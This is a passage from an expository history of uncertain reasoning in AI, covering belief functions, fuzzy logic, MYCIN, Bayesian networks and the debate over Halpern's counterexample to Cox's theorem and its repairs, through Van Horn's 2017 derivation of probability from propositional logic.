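Other researchers thought the problem was measuring uncertainty with a single number. Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, usually called Dempster-Shafer theory in AI, lets a reasoner leave part of their belief uncommitted. Suppose Holmes thinks there is an even chance that Watson is joking, and that a joke would tell him nothing about the alarm. Watson's call then gives "the alarm is ringing" a belief of 0.5 and "the alarm is silent" a belief of 0. The other 0.5 is assigned to the two possibilities jointly. If Holmes also trusts Mrs Gibbons to degree 0.9, the chance that neither call is reliable is 0.5 × 0.1, and his belief that the alarm is ringing becomes 0.95. When all the evidence points the same way, this calculation is the same as MYCIN's combination rule. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, Shafer finds similar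 arguments in the work of George Hooper and James Bernoulli, both born decades before Thomas Bayes.

Shafer used uncommitted belief to answer the question about life around Sirius, where equal probabilities gave life a different value on each of two lists of possibilities. A belief function can assign 0 to both life and its absence on either list, so dividing the possibilities more finely does not change the belief in life. Van Horn replies that the two lists express different information. He also points out that nobody is completely ignorant in practice, and that theories using two numbers for belief lose the simple rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility. A doctor with a belief of 0.3 in an infection and 0.2 in its absence has to decide what to do with the remaining 0.5 before she can weigh the costs of treatment. Later proposals use sets of probabilities for such cases.

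Bayesians could also represent weak evidence within probability. In Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, a person has low confidence in a probability if she is likely to change it when new information arrives. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias may both give heads a probability of 0.5. After eight heads in ten tosses, the first person still says 0.5, but the second says 9/12, or 0.75, if she started with all biases equally likely.

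Possibility theory, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed, also uses two numbers for each proposition, one for how possible it is and one for how certain it is. A proposition is certain to the extent that its denial is impossible. For someone who knows nothing about Sirius, life and no life there are both fully possible, and neither is at all certain. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the possibilities of A and B, whereas the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both are true.

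Fuzzy logic measures degrees of truth rather than plausibility. Giving "A and B" the smaller of the values of A and B is defensible in fuzzy logic, because "Jim is tall and Jim is not tall" can be partly true of a man of five feet eleven, even after someone has measured him, whereas "the coin landed heads and the coin did not land heads" is impossible. To bring vague statements into a theory of plausibility, Van Horn suggests reasoning about the proposition "Mary said that Jim is tall", which is either true or false. Hosni and Landes regard truth and belief as largely independent dimensions, both of which an AI system may have to handle.

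AI researchers often confused belief with vagueness. When a MYCIN rule had several conditions, the program took the smallest of their certainty factors, as in fuzzy logic, although the factors concerned belief. If grimacing supports chest pain with 0.7, clutching the throat supports shortness of breath with 0.9, and the two symptoms together support a heart attack with 0.9, MYCIN gives a heart attack a certainty factor of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for a patient who does both. Stronger evidence of breathlessness would not change this result. Ben Wise and Max Henrion, in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, found methods of reasoning under uncertainty hard to compare because probability concerned belief in a hypothesis, fuzzy sets concerned vagueness and Dempster-Shafer theory concerned the support that evidence gives.

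### Cox's theorem enters the debate

By 1985 the defenders of probability in AI felt so ignored that they started their own conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Simon Parsons, a researcher in the field, recalled their "frosty reception" and said that mainstream opinion held that probabilistic methods needed too much computation and data for realistic applications.

Peter Cheeseman was among the most combative defenders of probability. *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) claimed that the many schemes for handling uncertainty in the AI literature were unnecessary because probability was all anyone needed. In *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, from the same year, he argued that fuzzy methods seemed to fill a gap only because people thought of probabilities as frequencies, and that the gap disappears once a probability is taken to measure belief in a proposition. This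 argument works against fuzzy methods used to represent uncertainty, but it does not apply to degrees of truth.

Cox's theorem gave these claims formal support. Joseph Halpern traces its use in artificial intelligence in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*. Cheeseman called the theorem the "strongest argument for use of standard (Bayesian) probability theory" in 1988. In 1986, Eric Horvitz, Heckerman and Curtis Langlotz had used it as their basis for comparing probability with the alternatives. Heckerman later used it to set out axioms for changes in belief, which certainty factors were meant to measure.

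The theorem helps with such a comparison because each rival has to break one of its conditions. Using the smaller of two plausibilities as the plausibility of "A and B" breaks the requirement that a conjunction become more plausible whenever either of the plausibilities used to compute it rises. Belief functions break the rule that the plausibility of a denial depends only on the plausibility of the proposition. For example, before anyone telephones Holmes, his beliefs in "the alarm is ringing" and "the alarm is silent" are both 0. If a trustworthy neighbour then reports silence, his belief in silence may rise to 0.9 while his belief in ringing stays at 0.

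Dubois and Prade accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion Cheeseman drew from it. In *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, they pointed out that Cox's result holds only under strict monotonicity, which the smaller-number rule violates. They also objected that his axioms do not allow a difference between possibility and certainty, which belief functions and possibility theory exist to express. Because the axioms exclude two-number theories, it is unsurprising that they lead to a one-number theory. The statistician Dennis Lindley (1987) issued a challenge about performance, which Cox's theorem could not decide. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, he claimed that probability could do better anything the other methods could do, and worked through examples from fuzzy logic and belief functions.

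### Bayesian networks

Judea Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) gave the lasting answer to the practical objection that remained. A Bayesian network, which Heckerman calls a belief network, is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows between some of them. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables whose arrows point to it. A missing arrow expresses independence. For example, Watson's call depends on whether the alarm is ringing, and if Holmes knows that, a burglary makes no further difference to the chance that Watson calls. Several people invented the idea independently, beginning with Sewall Wright in 1921.

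The probability of any complete combination of values is the product of the entries that apply to it, one from each table. The network therefore determines the full joint distribution, and with it the answer to any question about these variables. For Holmes's problem it needs far fewer numbers:

| Variable | Arrows from | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | none | 1 |
| Earthquake | none | 1 |
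| Alarm | burglary, earthquake | 4 |
| Radio newscast | earthquake | 2 |
| Watson's call | alarm | 2 |
| Mrs Gibbons's call | alarm | 2 |

The total is 12 numbers, whereas the unrestricted joint distribution needs 2⁶ − 1 = 63. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. If 30 yes-or-no variables have at most three incoming arrows each, 240 numbers are enough, whereas the unrestricted distribution needs more than a billion.

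The network also handles the earthquake correctly. Heckerman gives a burglary a prior of 0.01% and an earthquake 0.03%, and in his tables Watson calls 40% of the time when the alarm is silent. The two telephone calls raise the probability that the alarm is ringing from 1% to 17% and the probability of a burglary to 0.16%. The newscast then raises the probability of the alarm to 73% and lowers that of a burglary to 0.06%. MYCIN's factor of 0.99 would have put the probability of a burglary at about 0.8%. If nobody has telephoned, the newscast leaves the network's probability of a burglary at 0.01%, without a special rule.

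Networks also let experts give the numbers they know best. MYCIN's rules ran from symptom to disease, but doctors are more comfortable judging how often a disease produces a symptom. That frequency is a fairly stable property of the disease. The probability of disease given a symptom depends on how common the disease is, which is why the same test result meant a 15% chance of illness in one group and 82% in another. An expert can reverse an arrow and still describe the same distribution, so the arrows here represent dependence. Structural causal models add the stricter requirement that arrows represent causes.

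Pearl's networks removed the objection that probability requires too many numbers and too much calculation, but only for problems in which each thing depends directly on a few others. A variable with 20 incoming arrows needs 2²⁰ numbers, over a million, and the more arrows a network has, the longer the calculations take.

### A test in pathology

At each of the first three workshops on uncertainty in AI, someone argued that the choice of method hardly affected the performance of large programs. Heckerman doubted this because of his work on Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. Its designers began with a method inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory, which was popular in their group. They then switched to Bayes' rule without telling the expert testing the program, and after several cases he exclaimed that the results were fantastic.

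Heckerman followed this up with a formal test in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*. Pathfinder covered 51 diseases and more than 130 features, and all three methods started from the same probabilities, supplied by the expert. Simple Bayes assumed that features are independent given the disease. The odds-likelihood method, a close relative of certainty factors, also assumed that they are independent given its absence. Its probabilities for the 51 diseases did not add up to 1, so Heckerman rescaled them. The third method, naive Dempster-Shafer, was the one Pathfinder originally used.

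Heckerman drew 26 difficult cases from the expert's files, and a trainee pathologist recorded the features of each. From these lists, the expert gave his own probabilities for the diseases, then revised them after seeing the output of the three methods. He had also stated how bad each combination of disease and diagnosis would be. Heckerman used these judgments and the revised probabilities to calculate the best diagnosis in each case. Simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method each gave that diagnosis in 17 of the 24 usable cases, and naive Dempster-Shafer gave it in 12. Heckerman estimated that using the Dempster-Shafer method was, on average, as bad for the patient as roughly an extra 1 in 100 chance of death.

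That is good evidence that the method can matter, and much weaker evidence for probability in general. Heckerman warned against extending the result to other domains. The same expert supplied the probabilities and set the standard, so the test measured agreement with that expert, not with the patients' true diseases. Both totals of usable cases leave out two cases whose feature lists confused the expert. Simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method failed in those two cases, giving every disease a belief of zero.

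The Dempster-Shafer method was also a poor representative of its theory, and Heckerman described it as the work of novices. It could only add up support. If a disease has a prior of 0.3 and a pathologist records ten features that have no bearing on it, each feature contributes 0.3, and the combined belief before rescaling is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 0.97. The odds-likelihood method broke the rules of probability before rescaling, yet it did as well as simple Bayes on the decisions. The expert rated the probabilities from simple Bayes higher, although the statistical evidence for that difference was modest.

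### The theorem and the working method

The working method did more than Cox's theorem to bring probability back. Cox had published the theorem 23 years before McCarthy and Hayes complained that the numbers were not available. His proof that ideal reasoners follow the rules of probability could not supply two million numbers, but it became relevant to people building programs once a network needed only a few hundred.

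Shortliffe's own change of position fits this account. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe described the limitations of certainty factors and recommended belief networks as a promising way to build expert systems. They stressed that belief networks resembled certainty factors but were firmly based on probability. Cox's theorem had persuaded some of the people who built these systems. Heckerman found Cox's proof the most convincing derivation of probability, but he noted in the same work that AI researchers were still arguing, despite the proof, about whether probability was adequate. The proof seems to have given a minority confidence in a programme that others joined once it worked, though the surviving accounts come mostly from that minority.

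*The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (2013) argues more generally against relying on such theorems in AI, because they do not show that a probabilistic model suits any particular task. A situation usually allows many probabilistic models, some far less sensible than a model that breaks the axioms. Holmes could build a less sensible probabilistic model by setting the prior chance of a burglary at 50% and leaving the rest of his network unchanged. Two telephone calls, one of them from a practical joker, would then raise his probability of a burglary to 94%, and his reasoning would meet Cox's conditions as fully as with the realistic prior.

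## 1994 to 2003: a counterexample to Cox's theorem and its repair

Both sides in the disputes of the 1980s took the mathematics of Cox's theorem for granted. In 1994 the logician Jeff Paris found a gap in the proof. He closed it with an extra assumption that he admitted was not very appealing. Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, quotes his remark that once someone fills in the details "some of the attractiveness of the original is lost". In 1996 Halpern showed that the theorem fails under the conditions people usually quoted for it. He constructed a way of assigning plausibilities that meets those conditions but that no rescaling turns into probability.

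The gap is in the step that turns "and" into multiplication. Cox calculated the plausibility of three propositions together in two ways and concluded that F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). Each proposition corresponds to the set of possibilities in which it is true, so "the die shows an even number" corresponds to {2, 4, 6}. Cox's argument works for particular numbers x, y and z only if there are four sets, one inside another, such that each number is the plausibility of one set given the next larger one.

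With a fair die, one face is half of a set of two faces, and those two are half of a set of four. A third 1/2 would need a set of eight faces, so the die does not determine whether F(1/2, F(1/2, 1/2)) equals F(F(1/2, 1/2), 1/2). A finite domain (a finite list of possibilities) has only finitely many nested sets, so the two-way calculation establishes the equation for only finitely many triples of numbers. Cox's proof differentiates the equation, which makes sense only if it holds throughout a range of values.

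Paris repaired the proof by adding a density assumption. It states that for any three numbers between 0 and 1 and any margin of error, however small, the domain contains four nested sets such that the plausibilities of each smaller set given the next larger one lie within that margin of the three numbers. Because F is continuous, an equation that holds arbitrarily close to every triple of numbers also holds at every triple, and the rest of the proof goes through. In 1999 Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, described Paris's proof as the only correct and rigorous one he knew. But no finite domain can satisfy the density assumption, and many domains that interest AI researchers are finite.

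### A reasoner with three grades of belief

A simpler example makes Halpern's easier to follow. Suppose a reasoner gives a proposition 1 if the information guarantees it, 0 if the information rules it out, and 1/2 otherwise. Its plausibility for not-A is always 1 minus its plausibility for A. Its plausibility for "A and B" is always the smaller of its plausibilities for A and for B given A. So the reasoner satisfies both of Cox's assumptions about how plausibilities depend on one another.

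No rescaling turns these grades into probabilities. Take three possibilities a, b and c. The reasoner gives 1/2 to "a or b", 1/2 to "a" given "a or b", and 1/2 to "a" outright. The probability of "a" must equal the probability of "a or b" times the probability of "a" given "a or b", so the number that replaces 1/2 would have to equal its own square. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, and those already stand for the impossible and the certain.

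Dubois and Prade published an example of this kind in 1990, in which F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y, and S(x) = 1 − x. The requirement that F be strictly increasing excludes it, since the three-grade reasoner has F(1/2, 1/2) and F(1/2, 1) both equal to 1/2. Cox's own condition that F be twice differentiable also excludes this F, which is not differentiable where x = y.

Another requirement of Aczél's also excludes the three-grade reasoner. In one version of the theorem, he required that the plausibility of "A or B", when A and B cannot both be true, depend only on the plausibilities of A and B. The three-grade reasoner violates this because it gives "a" and "b" 1/2 each whether or not c is possible, but gives "a or b" 1/2 while c is possible and 1 once c is ruled out.

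### Halpern's twelve possibilities

A defender of Cox can dismiss the three-grade reasoner as too coarse, but that objection doesn't apply to Halpern's example. There, S(x) = 1 − x, and the plausibilities of mutually exclusive propositions add. F is infinitely differentiable, commutative, and strictly increasing wherever its arguments are above 0.

The domain has twelve possibilities in four groups of three, and each possibility has a weight.

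| Group | Weights | First given first two | First two given all three | First given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 (× 10⁴) | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 (× 10⁸) | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 (× 10¹⁸) | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In an ordinary probability distribution, the plausibility of one set given another is the fraction of the second set's weight that lies in the first, and the last entry would be 3/19. When the information leaves all three possibilities of group 4 open, Halpern moves a small weight, δ × 10¹⁸, from the first of them to the second. If the information excludes any of the three, he uses the original weights. So the plausibility of the first possibility is still 3/5 given the first two, but it drops from 3/19 to (3 − δ)/19 given all three.

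Each row of the table fixes one value of F, because the last column combines the two steps before it. (Halpern writes the step between the smaller sets first.) The four rows together give:

F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19

F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19

Groups 2 and 4 give the first line, and groups 1 and 3 give the second. If F were associative, the two results would be equal, but they differ by δ/19, so no associative F fits these plausibilities. A rescaling into probabilities would give an associative F that rescales two plausibilities, multiplies them and scales the product back, so no such rescaling exists.

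This contradiction never appears in the reasoner's own answers. The pair 3/5 and 5/11 occurs in group 1 and the pair 5/11 and 11/19 in group 2, but no four nested sets among the twelve possibilities have all three plausibilities in succession. F has to take particular values at only finitely many points, and Halpern proves that a smooth increasing function can pass through them all.

For any single state of information, the reasoner's plausibilities are an ordinary probability distribution, but it does not always update them by conditionalization. Suppose it learns that one of the first two possibilities in group 4 is true. Conditionalization would keep their earlier ratio of 3 − δ to 2 + δ, but Halpern's reasoner returns to 3 to 2.

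Halpern chose δ small enough that the shift never reverses a comparison between two conditional probabilities, although it can break a tie, as it does with the two values of 3/19. With his weights, δ has to be below 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, because otherwise the weight he moves would be large enough relative to the weights of 3, 2 and 6 in group 1 to reverse comparisons that depend on them. Every plausibility in the example is then within 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ of a true probability.

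The example also refutes the versions of the theorem that Heckerman, Horvitz and Langlotz had used in AI, because it satisfies their conditions on F and S. It does not refute Aczél's version, which assumes infinitely many plausibility values. But Halpern doubted that its assumptions closed the corresponding gap in Aczél's proof, and Aczél told Halpern that he knew of the problem. A slightly altered version of the example refutes part of a 1973 theorem by Terrence Fine about reasoners who rank propositions without using numbers.

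### Snow's correction

Halpern had mistakenly listed Cox among the people who overlooked the gap. In *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, Snow (1998) replied that Cox had made the assumption that defeats the counterexample. The next year, in a mailing list message titled *Cox's Theorem* (1999), Snow located the assumption on page 6 of Cox's 1946 paper, directly after the associativity equation. He said he was writing because other scholars had criticised a colleague for relying on the theorem.

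In *Re: Cox's Theorem*, Halpern (1999) admitted with some embarrassment that Snow was right about the 1946 paper, but maintained that this changed neither his results nor their meaning. In his longer reply, he argued that the correction "makes matters worse". Cox had assumed that F is associative for all numbers. Any associative function with continuous second derivatives is multiplication on some scale, whether or not it has anything to do with propositions, so anyone who accepts the assumption has already accepted much of the theorem.

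The rule for "not" raises the same difficulty. Cox needed S(S(x)) = x to hold for all numbers, and he needed the same of the equation that makes the two routes to "rain without wind" agree. Halpern had seen only Paris discuss the second requirement. In his 1978 paper, Cox avoided it by assuming S(x) = 1 − x from the start, which Halpern thought made the result less compelling.

Snow considered the matter closed, and in *counterexample to cox* (1999) he called it a "false counterexample incident". He explained that by 1978 Cox no longer needed the associativity assumption, because he was treating the rules of probability as relationships among variables and had stated what values those variables could take. Snow was more troubled by Cox's followers, who in his view had turned the theorem into a law requiring every reasoner to use a single probability distribution, though Cox himself had held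 other views. Halpern replied in *Re: counterexample to cox* (1999) that Cox's opinions were irrelevant, and that anyone who uses such an argument has to list its assumptions carefully, which very few people had done. He added that he was still a fan of probability.

Snow was right about what Cox wrote, but Halpern had the stronger argument about how much the theorem shows. The theorem is true if, besides the usual conditions on F and S, associativity and both equations for S hold for all numbers. But Jaynes had recommended it on the ground that a consistent reasoner gets the same answer by every route. Halpern's reasoner gets the same answer by every route its domain contains, yet its plausibilities cannot be rescaled into probabilities.

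### Repairs and their costs

The most direct repair is to state explicitly Cox's assumptions that F is associative for all numbers and that S satisfies both of its equations for all numbers. The theorem then applies to finite domains, but the reasoner has to accept conditions on numbers that are not the plausibility of any of its propositions. Someone who reasons only about the die must accept a condition on three successive halves, which cannot occur with the die. Halpern saw no reason for such conditions except that they provably hold for the values that do occur.

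The other repairs add propositions, and one example shows why that works. Suppose Halpern's reasoner must also handle a spinner with 19 equally plausible sectors, containing nested sets of 3, 5, 11 and 19 sectors. The plausibilities of each set given the next larger one are 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, the triple that was missing from the twelve possibilities. The set of three sectors has plausibility 3/19. When calculated through the set of five, this plausibility must equal F(3/5, 5/19), but group 4 has already fixed F(3/5, 5/19) at (3 − δ)/19. The reasoner therefore cannot use the same F for the spinner and the original twelve possibilities unless δ is zero.

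Halpern formalised this idea in two ways. One is to assume that irrelevant events, such as tosses of a fair coin, can be added to the domain until the density assumption holds. Savage made a similar assumption in his theory of preferences. The reasoner then needs plausibilities for events it has no interest in, which must also obey all the rules.

Halpern's alternative keeps every domain finite but requires the same F and S in all of them, so the necessary triples can be spread across domains instead of all occurring in one. A plausibility of 1/2 then expresses the same strength of belief about a spinner as about a disease. Halpern thought this requirement was perhaps the most reasonable one to add. The approach fits Jaynes's practice of starting every problem with a finite set of propositions and taking limits afterwards. Both of Halpern's formulations rule out a reasoner with finitely many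 grades of belief, however fine those grades are.

Van Horn made this kind of assumption an explicit requirement in 2003 and called it universality. It has two parts. First, there is always a permitted plausibility value between any two numbers in the range. Second, for any three permitted values, some consistent state of information about three propositions gives the first proposition the first value, the second proposition the second value given the first proposition, and the third proposition the third value given the other two.

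Van Horn defended universality by arguing that a logic of plausibility should be as general as ordinary logic, which applies to every subject. Mathematicians would have made little progress if each new subject had needed its own rules of inference. In his view, a logic of plausibility should at least handle three unrelated propositions with almost any plausibilities. He also objected that Halpern had never explained why anyone would want a notion of belief with only finitely many grades.

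He also denied that a finite list of propositions implies a finite list of plausibilities, because a proposition's plausibility depends on the background information too. Suppose someone knows only that a point lies on the perimeter of a right triangle, and considers the proposition that it lies on the vertical side. If the base is 3, the height 4 and the hypotenuse 5, the natural plausibility is 4/12, or 1/3, and it changes smoothly with the triangle's shape. Van Horn says it approaches certainty as the triangle gets taller, but if plausibility is proportional to length, it stays below 1/2, because the hypotenuse is always longer than the vertical side. The plausibility of the negation covers the upper half of the scale, however, so this one example still produces a continuum of plausibilities.

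Van Horn's reply succeeds if the reasoner must be ready for every possible state of information. But a diagnostic program that receives only answers to a fixed questionnaire has finitely many states of information, so Halpern's objection still applies to it. Van Horn conceded that he could not make a compelling case for all his requirements, and he noted that Philippe Smets had derived belief functions from a different set of requirements. In 2017 Van Horn published another derivation, which starts from propositional logic alone.

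Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin worked directly on finite domains in papers of 2000 and 2001 that Van Horn summarises. They replaced universality with conditions that, roughly, let a reasoner divide a possibility into finer cases without learning anything, and add new information that has no bearing on the old. They also replaced the rule for "not" with a requirement that, when A and B are mutually exclusive, the plausibility of "A or B" increases strictly with the plausibility of each. Their approach still assumes that the domain can grow, but expresses this as a condition on how possibilities divide.

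### Dropping continuity

In their 2006 preprint *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, Dupré and Tipler tried to do without density, continuity and associativity. They objected to assuming continuity for propositions, which are finite strings of symbols. Their theory assigns a plausible value to any unknown number, such as a child's weight or the temperature outside. The plausibility of a proposition is the plausible value of a quantity that is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false.

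Two of their axioms give the product rule. The rescaling axiom implies that multiplying an unknown quantity by a constant multiplies its plausible value by the same constant, as in converting pounds to ounces. The other axiom applies when a quantity is replaced by zero if a proposition A is false. The plausible value of the result may depend on the original quantity only through that quantity's plausible value given A.

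Suppose a market trader's plausible value for tomorrow's takings, given a dry day, is $300. Consider a contract that pays her takings if the day is dry and nothing if it is wet. By the second axiom, this contract has the same plausible value as one that pays $300 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one. By rescaling, that is 300 times the value of a contract that pays $1 on a dry day, which is the plausibility of a dry day. If this plausibility is 0.6, the contract has a plausible value of $180. If we replace the takings with a quantity that is 1 if she sells out and 0 otherwise, the same argument gives the ordinary product rule for "dry and sold out".

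Rescaling also excludes Halpern's example. If multiplying the first argument of F by a constant always multiplies the result by that constant, then F(x, y) = x F(1, y) = xy, so δ must be zero. Dupré and Tipler concluded that the counterexample fails wherever plausibility has a natural meaning independent of scale. They also described Halpern's function as two slightly different probability distributions joined in an unnatural way.

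Their axioms are simple but stronger than they seem. Dawid's temperature forecaster reported medians, and a median is a reasonable best guess that obeys the rescaling axiom. Suppose the trader reports medians too, and the chance of a dry day is 0.6. If she is sure of taking $300 on a dry day, the median value of the contract is $300. If her takings on a dry day are equally likely to be $100, $300 or $500, their median given a dry day is still $300, but the median value of the contract is $100. She has violated the second axiom without making any obvious error of logic. That axiom already requires best guesses to behave like averages, and the product rule follows quickly from there. The axioms also bring back density in another form, because they allow unknowns to take any real value.

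### A reasoner with a finite domain

Halpern asked what his result meant for the use of probability and answered "Not much", because probability has many other justifications. The size of δ also supports his answer. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a program would store 3/19 and (3 − δ)/19 as the same number. If the reasoner used its plausibilities as betting prices and also accepted bets that are called off when a condition fails, an opponent could build a Dutch book against it. The guaranteed loss would be δ/19 per dollar staked, less than a millionth of a dollar on a stake of a trillion dollars.

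Other counterexamples with a strictly increasing F may not be this close to probability. Halpern conjectured that every function that satisfies Cox's assumptions is in some sense close to one that is isomorphic to probability, but he did not define "close".

Readers of Jaynes who have argued about the counterexample online tend to treat it as a technicality of very small problems. Thirty tosses of a fair coin, split into three blocks of ten, show why. Each block has 1,024 equally likely outcomes. One set can restrict the first block, a smaller set the first two, and a still smaller one all three. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, some choice of these nested sets has successive conditional probabilities within a thousandth of them. Associativity therefore holds on a fine grid, and an F that changes only gradually between grid points cannot depart far from associativity elsewhere. But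 the argument needs a numerical limit on how quickly F can change. Differentiability alone does not set one, and Halpern's F is infinitely differentiable.

The extra assumptions matter more for a system with a coarse scale. A program that marks every claim as refuted, open or proved can follow the rules of the three-grade reasoner exactly. It marks a plan with several open steps as open, however likely or unlikely each step is to work. This discards information a planner would want, but it involves no contradiction, and neither does the smaller-number rule in general.

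No digital computer satisfies the density assumption, because it can store only finitely many numbers. Rounding can also make the product of three stored probabilities depend on which two the machine multiplies first. These limits don't undermine probability as an ideal, because an ideal reasoner may have unlimited precision. But a safety argument that assumes a particular machine meets Cox's conditions has a false premise. Such an argument needs a theorem that small departures from the conditions lead only to small departures from probability, and Halpern's conjecture is a first guess at that theorem.

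## Since 2017: deriving probability from propositional logic alone

Most repairs to Cox's theorem kept his plan. They began with unknown functions for "and" and "not", added something like the density assumption, and solved the resulting equations. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, credits Clayton and Waddington with an entirely new proof. They started from 11 assumptions that they considered easier to accept than Cox's, and proved density and strict increase of the rule for "and", both of which other versions had to assume.

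One of Clayton and Waddington's assumptions is that renaming propositions makes no difference. Suppose a reasoner knows only that exactly one of five propositions is true. If she swaps the names of two of them, she still knows the same thing, so the two must be equally plausible. They proved that in certain problems of this kind, which they call N-urns, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases. Laplace had defined probability as this ratio. Van Horn then found a way to turn every question in propositional logic into an N-urn, so he needed only four assumptions.

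### Four requirements

Propositional logic uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine symbols such as a and b, each of which stands for a proposition. A conclusion follows from a premise if it is true in every case where the premise is true. Van Horn wanted to extend this relation to uncertain conclusions with a single function that takes a premise and a query and returns the plausibility of the query given the premise. He compares it to a function in a programming language that receives two strings of symbols and no other information. If a stands for "the sun will rise tomorrow", the function treats a like any other symbol unless the premise includes something about sunrises.

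Each of his four requirements preserves a property that logical consequence already has:

- Logically equivalent premises give the same plausibility, and so do queries that are equivalent given the premise. If the lamp is on exactly when the switch is up, "the lamp is on" and "the switch is up" are equally plausible.
- Defining a new symbol changes nothing else. A reasoner can introduce "storm" as shorthand for "rain and wind", and the plausibility of rain stays the same.
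- Irrelevant information changes nothing. A premise is irrelevant if it is consistent and shares no symbols with the query or the other premises. Learning how a coin landed does not affect the plausibility of rain.
- If the premise guarantees that B is true whenever A is, but not the reverse, then A is strictly less plausible than B. "The die shows 2" is less plausible than "the die shows an even number".

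The first two requirements together imply that renaming symbols makes no difference, and that a symbol is exactly as plausible as its negation if the premise is symmetric between the two. This is a form of the disputed principle of spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, which Jaynes had to add as a separate requirement. Van Horn can prove it because his function uses no information except the form of the premise. Anyone who thinks a reasoner may favour "the sun will rise" over its denial, without stating the reason as a premise, will object to that restriction more than to any of the four requirements.

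The fourth requirement excludes the reasoner with three grades of belief. Van Horn notes that this reasoner meets the first three requirements, but when exactly one of a, b and c is true, it gives 1/2 to both "a" and "a or b". Any finer scale with finitely many grades also fails, because a premise can link any number of symbols in a chain, each implying the next, and these symbols must then all have different plausibilities.

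### Counting truth assignments

A truth assignment marks each symbol as true or false. Van Horn's theorem is that, after a rescaling that preserves order, the plausibility of a query A given a premise X is a proportion of truth assignments:

P(A | X) = (number satisfying both A and X) / (number satisfying X)

Given the premise "a or b", the probability of a is 2/3. The two symbols have four possible truth assignments, and the premise excludes only the one in which both are false. Of the remaining three, a is true in two.

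The same example shows how the proof works. Let the new symbols t₁, t₂ and t₃ stand for "a and b", "a and not b" and "b and not a". By the second requirement, adding these definitions doesn't change the plausibility of a. Given the premise, a is equivalent to "t₁ or t₂", so by the first requirement "t₁ or t₂" can replace a as the query. The premise and the definitions are together equivalent to "exactly one of t₁, t₂ and t₃ is true", plus definitions of a as "t₁ or t₂" and of b as "t₁ or t₃". The symbols a and b now appear only in their own definitions, which can be dropped by the second requirement. This leaves the plausibility of "t₁ or t₂" given that exactly one of the three symbols is true. Any query and premise reduce in this way, so the plausibility can depend only on the number of symbols in the query and the number in the premise, here 2 and 3.

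The third requirement implies that only the ratio of the counts matters. Adding the irrelevant premise that exactly one of four new symbols is true leaves the plausibility unchanged but splits each truth assignment into four, so the counts become 8 and 12.

The fourth requirement ensures that a smaller ratio means a strictly lower plausibility. For example, 3/5 is 9/15 and 2/3 is 10/15. If exactly one of 15 symbols is true, "one of the first nine is true" implies "one of the first ten is true" but not the reverse, so the first statement is strictly less plausible.

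The rules of probability then follow by arithmetic. If 12 assignments satisfy the premise, 6 of those satisfy B, and 2 of those 6 also satisfy A, then the probability of "A and B" is 2/12, which equals 6/12 × 2/6. Van Horn also proves that the four requirements are consistent by showing that the counting rule meets them all.

Unlike Cox's theorem, Van Horn's determines the probabilities themselves as well as the rules they follow. Reasoners who use his function can disagree only if they have different premises, so the premise has to include everything relevant. Suppose an electrician knows that each of two fuses blows 1% of the time, independently of the other. Given that at least one has blown, the probability that the first has is 0.01/0.0199, or just over 50%. Someone who knows only that at least one has blown would get 2/3.

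Facts that look irrelevant can also matter, as Van Horn shows with a puzzle by Joseph Bertrand. Three boxes have two drawers each, and every drawer holds a coin. One box has two gold coins, one has two silver coins and one has one of each. Someone opens the first drawer of the second box and finds gold, so that box is either the all-gold one or the mixed one. If it is the all-gold box, the other two boxes can be arranged in four ways, because they can stand in either order and the mixed box can have its gold coin in either drawer. If it is the mixed box, the other two can be arranged in only two ways. The probability that the other drawer holds gold is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, in agreement with Bayes' rule. Considering only the opened box would leave one possibility of each kind, which suggests 1/2.

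### Nine heads in a row

Suppose ten symbols stand for "toss 1 lands heads" to "toss 10 lands heads", and there are no other premises. There are 1,024 truth assignments. Only two of them have heads on all of the first nine tosses, one with heads on the tenth and one with tails, so the probability of heads on the tenth toss is still 1/2 after nine heads. It would also be 1/2 after nine tails. This is appropriate for someone who knows that the coin is fair, but not for someone who knows nothing about it.

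The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to build a logic of evidence in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He considered the function that gives equal weight to every truth assignment, but rejected it because using it, he wrote, would amount to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". He preferred a function that, for a single property such as landing heads, agrees with the second rain forecaster's rule and gives another head a probability of 10/11 after nine heads. Carnap did not claim that this was the only adequate function, and he later proposed a family of functions distinguished by a number λ. After nine heads, λ = 2 gives 10/11 again, a λ close to 0 makes another head almost certain, and a very large λ gives a probability close to 1/2.

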